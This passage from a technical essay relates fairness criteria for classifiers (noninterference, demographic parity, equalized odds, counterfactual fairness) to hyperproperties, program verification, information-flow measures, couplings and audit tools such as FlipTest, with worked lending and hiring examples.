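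A weaker converse is true. If a deterministic classifier satisfies parity in every population where the features are independent of the group, it satisfies noninterference. For any x, one such population consists of people who all have features x, and parity there requires f(g, x) = f(g′, x). Noninterference is therefore equivalent to parity across all populations where the features are independent of the group, whereas an audit of approval rates covers only one population.

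Rule 3 satisfies parity as well, since its coin favours neither group.

| | Noninterference | Approval rate in A | Approval rate in B | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 (district) | satisfied | 80% | 20% | violated |
| Rule 2 (score, reversed for B) | violated | 50% | 50% | satisfied |
| Rule 3 (coin toss) | satisfied if the record includes the coin | 50% | 50% | satisfied |

### Reaching parity through proxies

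A lender could demand both conditions, but a bad rule can still satisfy them. Suppose a rule approves northerners with scores above 5 and southerners with scores of 5 or below. It doesn't use the group, so it satisfies noninterference. It approves 40 northerners and 10 southerners in group A, and 10 northerners and 40 southerners in group B. That makes 50 approvals in each group, so it also satisfies parity. But it's hardly better than Rule 2, because it refuses a southerner with a score of 9 and approves one with a score of 3, whichever group they belong to.

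*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines methods that use the protected attribute during training to make the groups' rates more equal, but produce a classifier that never receives it. In one experiment, Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates and an employer who had always hired on the basis of work experience. Women averaged five years of experience and men eleven, and an ordinary classifier trained on this hiring history hired men at a higher rate. A classifier trained for parity came close to equal rates by also using hair length, which had no bearing on the job. It rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier would have hired, and hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary classifier would have rejected.

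This is arbitrary and harmful within a group, since a woman with more experience may lose out to one with longer hair. Lipton and colleagues also point out that employers gain an incentive to collect information that predicts sex but not performance, because it makes parity easier to reach.

When the features completely determine the group, so that a = k(x) for some function k, banning use of the attribute has no effect. Any rule f(a, x) can be rewritten as f(k(x), x), which never reads the attribute and passes the two-run check, but gives every real applicant the same decision as before. For example, if all of A lived in the north and all of B in the south, the rule that combines district and score would treat every applicant as Rule 2 does. The check would still accept it, because it would compare a northern member of A with a hypothetical northern member of B, who would get the same decision.

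Lipton and colleagues argue for using the attribute openly. They show that, under mild assumptions, the most accurate way to give the groups prescribed approval rates is to rank each group's members by their probability of success and set a separate cut-off for each group. A classifier without access to the attribute can't be more accurate at the same approval rates. Separate cut-offs also preserve the ranking within each group, and a lender can choose them so that nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a loan. But they violate noninterference, and their legal status is debated, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge.

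The reliance on proxies is more than an accident of particular training methods. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, considered the most accurate prediction of a number, such as a salary, that satisfies parity without using the attribute. They proved for two groups, under mild conditions, that this prediction depends on the features through only two quantities. One is the ordinary best prediction from x. The other is proportional to

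Pr[a = A | x] / Pr[a = A] − Pr[a = B | x] / Pr[a = B],

which measures how much more typical the features are of one group than of the other. In the population of two districts, this expression is 1.2 for northerners and −1.2 for southerners. Divol and Gaucher conclude that the optimal predictor relies on an estimate of the missing attribute and so implements disparate treatment indirectly. Earlier research had reached the same conclusion for classifiers. They nevertheless consider such predictors important in practice, because the law may forbid direct use of the attribute, or nobody may know it when the decision has to be made.

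*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds an objection about incentives. In computer science, a classifier of this type could reach parity between men and women by favouring people in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in machine learning. This would disadvantage women in machine learning, which could reinforce the existing division between subfields.

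### The corrected lemma

Strict noninterference leaves no room for exceptions that people might consider justified. For instance, the lender with a cut-off of 6 for younger applicants and 8 for older ones might argue that people near retirement have less time to repay. To allow for such exceptions, Teuber and Beckert introduced a function R(a, x) that sorts people into categories. A classifier satisfies restricted information flow if

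R(g, x) = R(g′, x) implies f(g, x) = f(g′, x).

The attribute may change the decision only where it also changes the category. In Lemma 2 of the conference version of their paper, Teuber and Beckert claimed that under this condition, the groups have equal approval rates within each category if the attribute and the features are independent. The extended version contains a correction because Marco Favier found a counterexample with four kinds of people.

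In Favier's population there are two groups, A and B, and one feature u, which is true or false. All four combinations are equally common, so the group and the feature are independent. The program returns u in category 0 and the opposite of u in category 1:

| Group | Feature u | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0 | approve |
| A | false | 1 | approve |
| B | true | 1 | refuse |
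| B | false | 0 | refuse |

Restricted information flow compares people with the same feature and category but different groups. There are no such people here, because the two with u = true belong to different categories, and so do the two with u = false. The program therefore satisfies the condition without having to treat anyone equally. Although it uses the categories, it approves every member of A and refuses every member of B in both of them.

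The proof of Lemma 2 relied on a further lemma, which Teuber and Beckert had justified by analogy with Lemma 1, restricting the sum to the people under consideration. The step that fails is the replacement of Pr[x | a = g] by Pr[x]. Inside a category r, this step would require

Pr[x | a = g, R = r] = Pr[x | R = r].

But in category 0, every member of A has u = true and every member of B has u = false. The group and the feature are independent in the whole population, but they become dependent when people are selected by a category that depends on both.

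The lender with the exception for older applicants is also a counterexample. Teuber and Beckert put older applicants with scores of 6 or 7 in one category and everyone else in another. Suppose that scores from 1 to 10 are equally common at every age. In the second category, the lender approves half of the younger applicants, those with scores from 6 to 10. The older applicants in that category have the eight scores other than 6 and 7, and the lender approves those with scores from 8 to 10, who are 37.5% of them.

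Teuber and Beckert had noted that KeY, an interactive theorem prover for programs, can prove restricted information flow for this lender's code. Such a proof would be correct, but it was a mistake to infer the approval rates from the code, because those rates also depend on the population, which program verification does not cover. They withdrew everything in the paper that relied on restricted or conditional information flow, but Lemma 1 and their results on fairness spread still hold.

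Lemma 2 holds if the category depends only on the features, since selecting people by their features alone preserves independence. But then two people with the same features always share a category, so restricted information flow becomes ordinary noninterference.

The same difficulty prevents Lemma 1 from extending to equalized odds, which compares people with the same true label. Suppose the lender still approves scores above 5, and members of A would repay if their score is at least 4, but members of B only if it is at least 8. Both premises of Lemma 1 hold, and both approval rates are 50%. But the lender approves only 50 of the 70 members of A who would repay, and all 30 in B. An equalized-odds version of the lemma would need the features to be independent of the group among people with the same label.

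### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in law

Noninterference resembles the absence of disparate treatment in US discrimination law, and demographic parity resembles the absence of disparate impact, but neither match is exact. Lipton and colleagues explain that disparate treatment includes both decisions based openly on a protected characteristic and intentional discrimination through proxies, such as literacy tests for voters. A lender who adopted Rule 1 to exclude group B would pass the two-run check but could still be guilty of disparate treatment. Disparate impact concerns practices that appear neutral but have an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, and Congress later codified it, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). *The Fairness Field Guide*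 (2022) emphasizes that unequal rates are not illegal in themselves. Under the common four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate counts as evidence of disparate impact, and Rule 1's ratio is 25%.

The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). For lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended its disparate-impact provisions in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026. The consumer-law organization NCLC reports that, under the rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. For employment, the Justice Department issued an opinion, dated June 9, 2026, that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's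 disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. As Zheliabovskii (2026) points out in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the opinion does not change the Civil Rights Act itself, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims against employers.

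## Equal group rates as a property of many runs

Two runs can refute noninterference, so it is natural to look for a condition on two runs that expresses equal group rates directly. The most literal candidate requires any two people from different groups to get the same decision:

f(a, x) = f(a′, x′) whenever a ≠ a′.

If one member of A gets a loan, every member of B must get one too. Every other member of A must then get one, because they also have to match the members of B. Only constant classifiers, which approve everyone or refuse everyone, meet this condition. They satisfy demographic parity, but so do Rule 2 and the lender who approves every score above 5, and both fail the condition.

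The matching candidate for equalized odds requires any two people with the same true label to get the same decision, which is also much too strong. The classifier that approves 45 of 60 people who would repay in one group and 15 of 20 in the other can satisfy equalized odds, but it fails this condition because it approves some people who would repay and refuses others. With two labels and two decisions, only the two constant classifiers, the perfect predictor and its exact reverse pass. If two people submit identical applications and only one of them would repay, a deterministic classifier can't be the perfect predictor or its reverse, so only the constant classifiers remain.

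### What the runs have to record

Equalized odds has a more basic problem, because a run does not include the true label. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after the decision, and never finds out for those it refuses. The runs must therefore also record the label, without letting the classifier read it. Clarkson and Schneider's model allows this, since its states may contain "prophecy variables", which hold information about the future. Once the runs include labels, equalized odds is a hyperproperty like demographic parity.

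Demographic parity also needs an addition, because a set contains each element only once. In the population of two districts, the eight northern members of A with a score of 7 have the same input and the same output, so they contribute a single run. Under Rule 1, the set contains twenty different runs for each group, ten of which are approvals. The rates appear equal, although the rule approves 80% of A and 20% of B. Clarkson and Schneider's formula for mean response time has the same weakness. It averages a set of times, so ninety-nine responses of half a second and one of ten seconds would have a mean of 5.25 seconds.

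One remedy is to give each person a number that the classifier ignores. Another is to record in each run how common its input is, much as Clarkson and Schneider record probabilities in the states of a probabilistic system. In both cases, the set of runs describes both a classifier and a population.

### Why demographic parity is not a safety property

Clarkson and Schneider call a hyperproperty a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it can produce a finite set of finite runs that proves the violation. Any other system that can produce those runs also violates the hyperproperty. A k-safety hyperproperty is one for which k runs are always enough. By their Theorem 1, a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty must still satisfy it after losing some of its runs.

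Demographic parity fails this test. Rule 2 approves 50 of the 100 people in each group. If the 50 refused members of B leave the population, the rule approves everyone who remains in B but only half of A. Parity is therefore not a safety hyperproperty, so it is not a k-safety hyperproperty for any k.

Equality of group rates belongs to hyperliveness, the opposite class to hypersafety, as long as there is no limit on how many different applications may still arrive. A hyperproperty is in this class if every finite set of observed runs also occurs in some system that satisfies it. Suppose an auditor has seen 50 approvals in A and 50 refusals in B. If the next 100 decisions are 50 refusals in A and 50 approvals in B, both groups have an approval rate of 50%.

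Clarkson and Schneider classify the bound on mean response time as hyperliveness for the same reason. They add that a limit on the maximum response time would be a safety property. Replacing the mean with the maximum gives a different condition that is easier to refute. The same is true of replacing parity with noninterference.

The classification determines which verification methods apply. Self-composition can verify every k-safety hyperproperty, but parity isn't one. Clarkson and Schneider left open whether general methods exist for verifying hyperliveness.

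*Hyper Hoare Logic* (Dardinier and Müller, 2023) provides a logic for proving properties of many runs of a program that terminates. Ordinary Hoare logic proves statements of the form "if P holds before the program runs, Q holds afterwards", where P and Q describe a single state. In Hyper Hoare Logic, P and Q describe a set of states. For demographic parity, P could say that the set consists of 200 particular applicants, and Q that the share of approvals is the same in both groups. The logic also has variables that cannot appear in the program and therefore keep their values, which could hold each applicant's number and true label. Dardinier and Müller proved that every true statement of this form about a program has a proof in their logic. But the proof need not be short, and for an arbitrary classifier it may amount to counting the approvals. They left automation to future work.

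### Bounds on leaked information

Limits on how much secret information a program may leak raise a similar problem. Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, found that the classification of such limits depends on how one measures the leak. They considered deterministic programs whose whole input is secret, with all inputs equally likely, and three measures:

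- Shannon entropy measures the attacker's average uncertainty about the secret, in bits.
- Min-entropy is based on the probability of guessing the secret in one attempt.
- Guessing entropy is the average number of attempts needed.

The leak is the difference between the attacker's uncertainty before and after seeing the output. Suppose there are four possible passwords. A login program that reports only whether a fixed guess is right leaks 0.81 bits of Shannon entropy and 1 bit of min-entropy, and saves the attacker 0.75 guesses on average. A program that prints the password leaks 2 bits by either entropy measure and saves 1.5 guesses.

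The classification also depends on whether the limit q is fixed in advance or supplied along with the program:

| Measure | Limit supplied with the program | Fixed limit above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | hyperliveness | hyperliveness |
| Min-entropy | safety, but not k-safety for any k | k-safety |
| Guessing entropy | safety, but not k-safety for any k | k-safety |

With equally likely inputs, the min-entropy leak is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outputs. A program leaks more than 1 bit if it has at least three different outputs, so three runs are enough to prove that it violates a 1-bit limit. In general, proving a violation of a q-bit limit requires ⌊2^q⌋ + 1 runs. This number grows with q, so no single k works for every limit. For guessing entropy, a limit of 1 requires up to five runs.

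Shannon entropy behaves differently because it is an average. However much the observed runs seem to leak, adding enough inputs that all produce the same output brings the average below any positive limit. Demographic parity is hyperliveness for a similar reason, since adding more people can offset any difference in rates that an auditor has seen.

The comparison fails when the leakage limit is zero. Yasuoka and Terauchi note that all three measures are zero exactly when the program satisfies noninterference. Their general statements about Shannon entropy therefore need an exception at zero, because two runs with different outputs prove a leak. Demographic parity also requires zero leakage, but only about the group. When the whole input is secret, zero leakage forces a constant output, as the literal condition on people from different groups did. But decisions can vary within each group when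 only the group is secret, so a single pair of runs cannot show whether parity holds.

Dardinier and Müller discuss the harder task of bounding a leak from both sides. An upper limit on the number of outputs is a safety hyperproperty, but an upper and a lower limit together are not, because removing runs can remove outputs and leave a program below the lower limit.

### Counting on a fixed population

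An auditor may know exactly who the applicants are, in which case no one can join to even out the rates and no one can leave. Clarkson and Schneider cover such cases by defining safety relative to a restricted kind of system, so that only systems of that kind count as possible continuations of what an observer has seen. Their example is Goguen and Meseguer's noninterference, which is a safety hyperproperty among deterministic machines but not among all systems.

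For a deterministic classifier and a fixed, finite population, demographic parity becomes a safety hyperproperty too, because the decisions on all the applicants settle the matter. The number of decisions needed to refute it follows from a short calculation. Let each group have n members, and suppose that every application is different, so a decision on one applicant reveals nothing about another. An auditor has seen p approvals in A and r refusals in B. Group A then has at least p approvals, and group B has at most n − r. This proves that A has the higher rate only if

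p > n − r, that is, p + r ≥ n + 1.

Refusals in A and approvals in B do not help to prove this. The same calculation applies with the groups exchanged, so refuting parity always takes at least n + 1 decisions. An auditor who picks the right decisions never needs more, because whenever A has more approvals than B, the approvals in A and the refusals in B total at least n + 1.

With 100 people in each group, the auditor needs 101 of the 200 decisions to prove that the rates differ. Rule 1 approves 80 people in A and refuses 80 in B, and any 101 of these 160 decisions are enough. One suitable pair of runs refutes noninterference for Rule 2.

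Allowing a gap of up to ε makes refutation harder. The auditor must show that p − (n − r) exceeds εn, which takes more than (1 + ε)n decisions. For a tolerance of 20 percentage points, this means at least 121. Proving that the gap is within the tolerance takes even more. Each unseen decision could move the gap by one point, and every gap still possible must lie between −20 and 20. At most 40 decisions can remain unseen, so the auditor needs at least 160. To prove exact parity, the auditor needs all 200.

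Knowing more about the classifier reduces these numbers. If the auditor knows that decisions depend only on group, district and score, one decision on a northern member of A with a score of 7 settles eight cases. Thirteen well-chosen decisions then cover 104 people, which is enough to refute parity for Rule 1.

Refuting equal rates for groups of different sizes requires the observed approvals as a share of A and the observed refusals as a share of B to add up to more than 1. The same calculation applies to equalized odds among people with the same label. If 60 people in one group would repay and 20 in the other, refuting equal approval rates among them takes at least 21 decisions, such as refusals for all 20 and an approval for one of the 60.

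A verifier could in principle join n + 1 copies of the program and check them as one, but with a million people in each group, that means a million and one copies. Yasuoka and Terauchi find a similar problem with leakage. If the number of possible inputs is limited, all their upper limits on leakage become k-safety properties, but k can be as large as the number of inputs, and they doubt this would lead to a practical method. A random sample can give strong evidence about the rates from far fewer decisions, but it can't prove them.

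Comparing rates is also harder for a computer than looking for a bad pair. In a loop-free program whose variables are all true or false, a violation of noninterference is one pair of inputs, which a solver can search for. Comparing rates can require counting inputs. Given any logical formula, we can build a classifier that approves members of A when the formula is true and members of B when its first variable is true. If all inputs are equally common, B's approval rate is one half, and A's is higher exactly when more than half of all inputs make the formula true. Deciding whether more than half do is a standard hard problem called MAJSAT, so deciding which group has the higher approval rate is at least as hard. Yasuoka and Terauchi use MAJSAT to prove that comparing a leak with a supplied limit is hard.

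### Proving equal rates by pairing people

No single pair can refute parity, but pairing up the two groups can prove it. Suppose A and B are the same size, and we can pair each member of A with a different member of B so that both people in every pair get the same decision. Then the groups have the same number of approvals. Conversely, if they have the same number of approvals, we can pair approved people with approved people and refused people with refused people.

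This is a simple case of a general theorem about couplings. A coupling of two probability distributions is a joint distribution over pairs whose first members follow one distribution and whose second members follow the other. Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017), in *Proving uniformity and independence by self-composition and coupling*, state that two distributions are equal exactly when some coupling makes the two members of every pair equal. A coupling can split one person's weight among several partners, so the groups need not be the same size.

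Rule 2 approves members of A with scores above 5 and members of B with scores of 5 or below. We can pair each member of A who has score s with a member of B who has score 11 − s. For example, a score of 8 in A goes with a score of 3 in B, and both people get a loan, while a score of 4 in A goes with a score of 7 in B, and neither does. For whole numbers, s > 5 holds exactly when 11 − s ≤ 5, so both people in every pair get the same decision and Rule 2 satisfies parity.

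This proof has a part about the program and a part about the population. The first part shows that two runs, one from each group, end in the same decision if their scores add up to 11. Self-composition can establish this if the verifier replaces the usual starting condition, score = score′, with score′ = 11 − score. The second part shows that the pairing uses everyone exactly once, which no analysis of the program could establish. It is true because each score belongs to ten people in each group.

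Noninterference pairs people from the two groups who have the same features. This pairing is a coupling of the groups only if the features have the same distribution in both, which is the independence condition in Teuber and Beckert's Lemma 1. Their lemma is therefore also a proof by coupling, with a pairing chosen without looking at the classifier.

To refute parity, we must show that every possible pairing contains a disagreement, so finding one pairing with disagreements is not enough. Under Rule 2, for example, every pair disagrees if we pair people with equal scores, even though the rates are equal. Under Rule 1, A has 80 approvals and B has 20. At most 20 pairs can consist of two approved people, and at most 20 of two refused people, so at least 60 of the 100 pairs must disagree however we pair people.

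The smallest possible share of disagreeing pairs equals the gap in approval rates, so the share in any particular pairing is an upper limit on the gap. If an auditor finds a pairing in which 5% of the pairs disagree, the rates differ by at most five points. If the member of B in each pair gets a loan whenever the member of A does, B's approval rate is at least as high as A's. This one-sided result follows from what Barthe and colleagues call the fundamental lemma of coupling.

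For equalized odds, the two people in a pair must also have the same true label. In the example, 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay, so each of the 20 needs three partners. The classifier approves 45 of the 60 and 15 of the 20, so we can pair each approved person in the second group with three approved people in the first, and each refused person with three refused people. Among those who would default, the classifier approves 10 of 40 in the first group and 20 of 80 in the second, so each person in the first group gets two partners.

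Rule 2 is simple enough for us to guess the pairing. For more complicated classifiers, researchers look for pairings in data or derive them from a causal model.

### Independence by self-composition

Barthe and colleagues also developed a way of proving independence that does not require splitting the population into groups first. Consider a program that picks a person at random and then classifies them. Demographic parity holds if the group and the decision are independent, which means that

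Pr[ group = g and decision = d ] = Pr[ group = g ] · Pr[ decision = d ] for all g and d.

The right-hand side is the probability of getting g and d when we run two independent copies of the program, each of which picks its own person, and take the group from one copy and the decision from the other. To prove independence, it is therefore enough to show that this self-composition produces each combination of group and decision as often as the original program does.

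Under Rule 1, the two probabilities differ. Of the 200 applicants, 80 belong to A and get a loan, so the original program produces this combination with probability 0.4. Half of all applicants belong to A and half get a loan, so the self-composition produces it with probability 0.25.

To prove that the two programs agree, we again use a coupling, this time of their random choices. For example, suppose a lender uses the application form with two yes-or-no questions and approves everyone who answers yes to the first. Members of A always give the same answer to both questions, and members of B never do. If the groups are equally large, we can write the population as a program that tosses a fair coin for each answer and assigns the applicant to A if the answers match.

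In the self-composition, the decision comes from the first copy and the group from the second. We let the first copy use the same first answer as the original program, so the decisions agree. The second copy tosses its own coin for its first answer. We then choose its second answer so that its two answers match exactly when the original program's two answers do, which makes the groups agree. This choice either copies or reverses a fair coin toss, so the second answer is still a fair and independent toss. The two programs therefore always produce the same group and the same decision, and the lender satisfies parity. Barthe and colleagues use a more general form of this argument to construct 2ⁿ random bits from n coin tosses so that any two are independent.

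Their method extends to independence under a condition, which is the form that equalized odds has. For people who would repay, the equation is

Pr[ g, d and repay ] · Pr[ repay ] = Pr[ g and repay ] · Pr[ d and repay ].

Both sides are now products, so the proof compares two copies of the program with two other copies. On the left, the group and the decision come from the same copy, and the other copy only has to pick someone who would repay. On the right, the group and the decision come from different copies, and both must pick someone who would repay. If the groups of 60 and 20 people who would repay come from a population of 200, then for the first group and approval, the left side is 0.225 · 0.4 and the right side is 0.3 · 0.3, which both equal 0.09.

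Barthe and colleagues checked their main examples with EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for programs that use randomness. The examples are short randomized algorithms, but the proofs take about 1,000 lines. The user has to supply the couplings and loop invariants, and they built the self-composed programs by hand. For a classifier, the user would also have to write the population as a program, and the theorem would hold only for that population model.

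### Logics that average over runs

A formal logic lets a user state a hyperproperty in a standard language and pass it to a general tool. HyperLTL, from *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extends a logic for single runs with the phrases "for all runs" and "for some run". These phrases let it express observational determinism, but not how common a run is.

As Ahmadian and Torfah recount, later logics added probabilities. HyperPCTL, from 2018, can compare the probabilities of events from different starting states of a random system. In 2020, researchers extended this approach to random systems in which some choices have no fixed probabilities, through a new version of HyperPCTL and a logic called PHL. HyperPCTL*, from 2021, assigns probabilities to conditions on several runs and allows arithmetic with the results. One of its formulas is true when one event is more likely than another by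 at least a constant c.

Ahmadian and Torfah's Quantitative Hyper-Logic, from August 2026, gives every formula a numerical value instead of true or false. The operators MIN, MAX and E take the minimum, maximum and average over runs. A condition after the symbol ∼ restricts the runs, so E then gives a conditional average. If a function equals 1 for approvals and 0 for refusals, its average is an approval rate.

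Ahmadian and Torfah take their main examples from security, but their syntax also covers demographic parity. The following formula is an adaptation and does not come from their paper:

MAX π₁. MAX π₂. | E π₁′ ∼ sameGroup(π₁, π₁′). approve(π₁′) − E π₂′ ∼ sameGroup(π₂, π₂′). approve(π₂′) |

The runs π₁ and π₂ only select two groups. The first average is the approval rate in the group of π₁, and the second is that in the group of π₂. The value is the largest gap between any two groups, so it is 0 under parity and 0.6 for Rule 1. For equalized odds, π₁ and π₂ must have the same true label, and each average must include only runs with that label.

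Probabilistic noninterference has almost the same form, except that π₁ and π₂ must have the same features, and each average covers only runs with the same features and group. The formula that Ahmadian and Torfah print for it, however, holds only the visible inputs fixed and so averages over the secret too. It therefore gives the value 0 to a program that outputs a secret fair coin toss, as if the program leaked nothing. Holding the secret fixed too and comparing the probabilities of the same output corrects this.

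The logic has addition and subtraction but no division, so it can't express a ratio of approval rates directly. It can still express the four-fifths rule using subtraction. Take a function that equals 0.8 for each approval in the more successful group and 0 for each denial. The rule holds if the function's average over that group, minus the other group's approval rate, is at most zero.

Ahmadian and Torfah's tool estimates the value of a formula from sampled runs. For averages alone, it can calculate the number of samples in advance, but with a maximum or minimum it has to keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough. For two known groups, the formula for parity reduces to the difference between two averages:

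| E π ∼ inA(π). approve(π) − E π ∼ inB(π). approve(π) |

To sample from one group, the tool runs the system and discards every run from the other group. If group B is 1% of the population, the tool needs about a hundred runs to get one sample from B.

The estimates also have a tolerance ε and may miss events with a probability below ε. In some comparisons, an exact tool for HyperLTL found rare violations where the statistical tool reported that the system satisfied the condition. This is a serious limitation for noninterference, which even one rare pair of runs can violate. It matters less for an approval rate, because people who make up a thousandth of a group can change the group's rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

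## Choosing the pairs: similarity, optimal transport and causal models

Noninterference pairs people who have the same features but belong to different groups, so it doesn't account for differences between the groups' features. To learn about group rates from pairs, an auditor has to compare people with different features, and needs a reason for each pairing. Researchers have proposed three reasons: the two people are similar for the task at hand, an algorithm has matched them, or one of them is what the other would have been in a different group.

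### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues start from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They assume a distance d(u, v) between any two people u and v, which is close to 0 if the two are similar for the task and close to 1 if they are very different. Their classifiers can be random. If p(u) is the probability that person u gets a loan, the condition is

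|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ d(u, v) for all people u and v.

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If the classifier reports its probabilities, two runs are enough to refute the condition. It resembles the tolerant version of noninterference, but the permitted difference depends on the pair of people. If we set the distance to 0 for people with the same features and to 1 for all other pairs, the condition becomes probabilistic noninterference.

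The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs. A lender who approves every applicant who scores above 5 treats scores of 5 and 6 as differently as possible, which the condition permits only if the distance between them is 1. If the lender instead approves each applicant with probability (score − 1)/9, the distance between neighbouring scores need only be 1/9.

How far apart can the approval rates of two groups be under this condition? The answer uses the earthmover distance. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people. The earthmover distance is the least work it takes to reshape one pile into the other, if moving a unit of earth from u to v costs d(u, v). In terms of couplings, it is the smallest possible average distance between the two people in a pair:

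EM(A, B) = min over all couplings of the average of d(u, v).

Dwork and colleagues proved that if d obeys the triangle inequality and never exceeds 1, the largest gap in approval rates that the condition allows is exactly EM(A, B). One half of the proof is short. For any coupling of the two groups,

approval rate of A − approval rate of B = average of p(u) − p(v) ≤ average of d(u, v).

The equality holds because the first members of the pairs make up group A and the second members group B. This works for every coupling, so we can choose the one with the smallest average distance between paired members. For the other half, Dwork and colleagues wrote the search for the most unequal classifier as a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints. Its dual, a second optimization problem with the same optimal value, is the search for that coupling.

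In the population of two districts, suppose that d is |score − score′|/9, plus a fixed amount δ if the applicants live in different districts, up to a maximum of 1. Every coupling of A and B pairs at least 60% of A with people from the other district. The coupling with the smallest average distance pairs exactly 60% this way and matches everyone with someone who has the same score, so the earthmover distance is 0.6 · δ. If δ is 0, every classifier that meets the condition satisfies demographic parity. If δ is 0.5, the gap can reach 30 points, as it does when a lender approves each northerner with probability 0.5 and rejects all southerners. If δ is 1, the condition permits Rule 1 and its gap of 60 points.

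The guarantee therefore depends on a judgement about how much living in another district matters for a loan. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying the assumption that a suitable distance is available is one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They imagine a regulator would impose the distance or a civil rights organization would propose it, and that it would be public and open to revision. They note that institutions already use such measures, including credit scores and the formulas by which colleges combine grades and test results. They expect machine learning to help with distances inside a group, but think that comparing people from different groups, which the bound on the gap depends on, may take human insight.

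Even an agreed distance may offer little protection if it places the groups far apart. In an example by Dwork and colleagues, a minority makes up 10% of the population. The distance divides everyone into two clusters according to something like credit score, and the lower cluster contains 90% of the minority and an equal number of other people. A lender could send everyone in the lower cluster an advertisement designed to deter them. This would deter 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, while treating similar people alike.

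They suggest matching the minority to the majority so that the total distance is as small as possible, then treating each member of the minority like their matches. This produces parity and preserves the condition within each group, but between the groups the condition holds only on average, with a limited violation. They also suggest changing the distance so that the strongest members of the minority count as similar to the strongest members of the majority. They connect this with the view that existing measures miss potential that people lacked the resources to develop.

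### Matching people by optimal transport

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) uses such a matching to audit classifiers. Given equally large samples of women and men, it looks for the one-to-one matching with the smallest total dissimilarity, called an optimal transport mapping. A pair's dissimilarity is the square of the summed differences between the two people's features. *FlipTest* then runs the classifier on both members of each pair and collects the pairs that receive different decisions. The positive flipset contains the women whom the classifier accepts while rejecting their male counterparts, and the negative flipset contains the women for whom these decisions are reversed.

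The two flipsets are the same size exactly when the classifier satisfies demographic parity in the sample. Each person appears in one pair, so the number of accepted women minus the number of accepted men equals the number of positive flips minus the number of negative flips. This is true of every one-to-one matching, however bad, so the difference in size adds nothing to a comparison of acceptance rates, but the matching also shows who flips.

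For Rule 2, for example, optimal transport pairs people with the same scores and produces 50 flips in each direction. To audit equalized odds, Black and colleagues match only people with the same true label.

Their first experiment used data from a list that Chicago compiled to identify people likely to be involved in violent crime. They deliberately built a biased classifier that relied only on age and previous narcotics arrests. It rated 1,290 black people high-risk but their white counterparts low-risk. The reverse happened in only four pairs. Black and colleagues then ranked the features by how much they differed within the pairs that received different ratings. Narcotics arrests came first, so the method recovered the bias they had planted.

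A second experiment used Lipton and colleagues' simulated job candidates and a classifier trained to equalize hiring rates. The classifier hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. Even so, 1,215 women were better off than the men they were matched with, and 715 were worse off. Those 715 had shorter hair and more work experience than the average woman, which fits Lipton and colleagues' findings.

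These results are evidence of unequal treatment, but not proof. Exact matching is slow for large samples and provides no counterpart for anyone outside the sample. It is also unstable. When Black and colleagues matched samples of 500 points from the same distribution, a point's counterpart changed drastically depending on which other points were in the sample. They therefore trained a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces artificial people and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Training also penalizes the first network for producing counterparts far from the original people. A woman's counterpart is then an artificial man, and the artificial men only approximately resemble the real ones.

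In the hiring experiment, the hiring rates differed by about three points, so an exact matching would have produced about 300 more positive flips than negative ones. The network's approximate matching produced a surplus of 500. In a separate test, Black and colleagues matched a distribution to itself, where a perfect matching would produce no flips. With a very complicated classifier, they found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, which they put at about 3% of the data each. Small flipsets may therefore be noise, and an empty flipset in a sample doesn't rule out flips elsewhere in the population.

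Choosing the cost function also takes judgement. In one simulation, people in the first group tend to have more previous arrests, and the classifier rates people with more arrests as riskier. Optimal transport matched people roughly by their rank within their own group and found 2,572 flips, all against the first group. FairTest, an older tool, compared people with similar numbers of arrests and found less discrimination in these subgroups than overall. Black and colleagues consider FairTest's comparison more suitable if arrests are a strong indicator of risk, and harder to justify if the feature has nothing to do with crime. They treat flips as a starting point for investigation, since an employer may have a legitimate reason for a difference.

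### Counterfactual fairness

A matching reflects how the groups differ, but not why. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) instead compares each person with the same person in a hypothetical world where they belong to another group. This requires a causal model with two parts. The background variables b stand for influences that nothing else in the model affects, such as a driver's temperament. The structural equations, written here as x = h(a, b), determine a person's features x from their group a and background b.

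Predicting the decision in the hypothetical world takes three steps. We infer what we can about b from the person's actual group and features, then change the group and keep b, and finally recompute the features and the decision. A classifier is counterfactually fair if

Pr[ f(g, h(g, b)) = d | a = g, x ] = Pr[ f(g′, h(g′, b)) = d | a = g, x ]

for all groups g and g′, all features x and every decision d. Both sides condition on the person's actual data because the background belongs to the actual person. The simplest way to meet the definition is to use only information that the group does not affect.

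If the group affects none of the features, h(g, b) and h(g′, b) are equal, and the definition reduces to noninterference. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025), which develops a logic for checking counterfactual fairness, similarly observes that without connections between the features, the check changes only the protected attribute.

### The classifier and the causal model as one program

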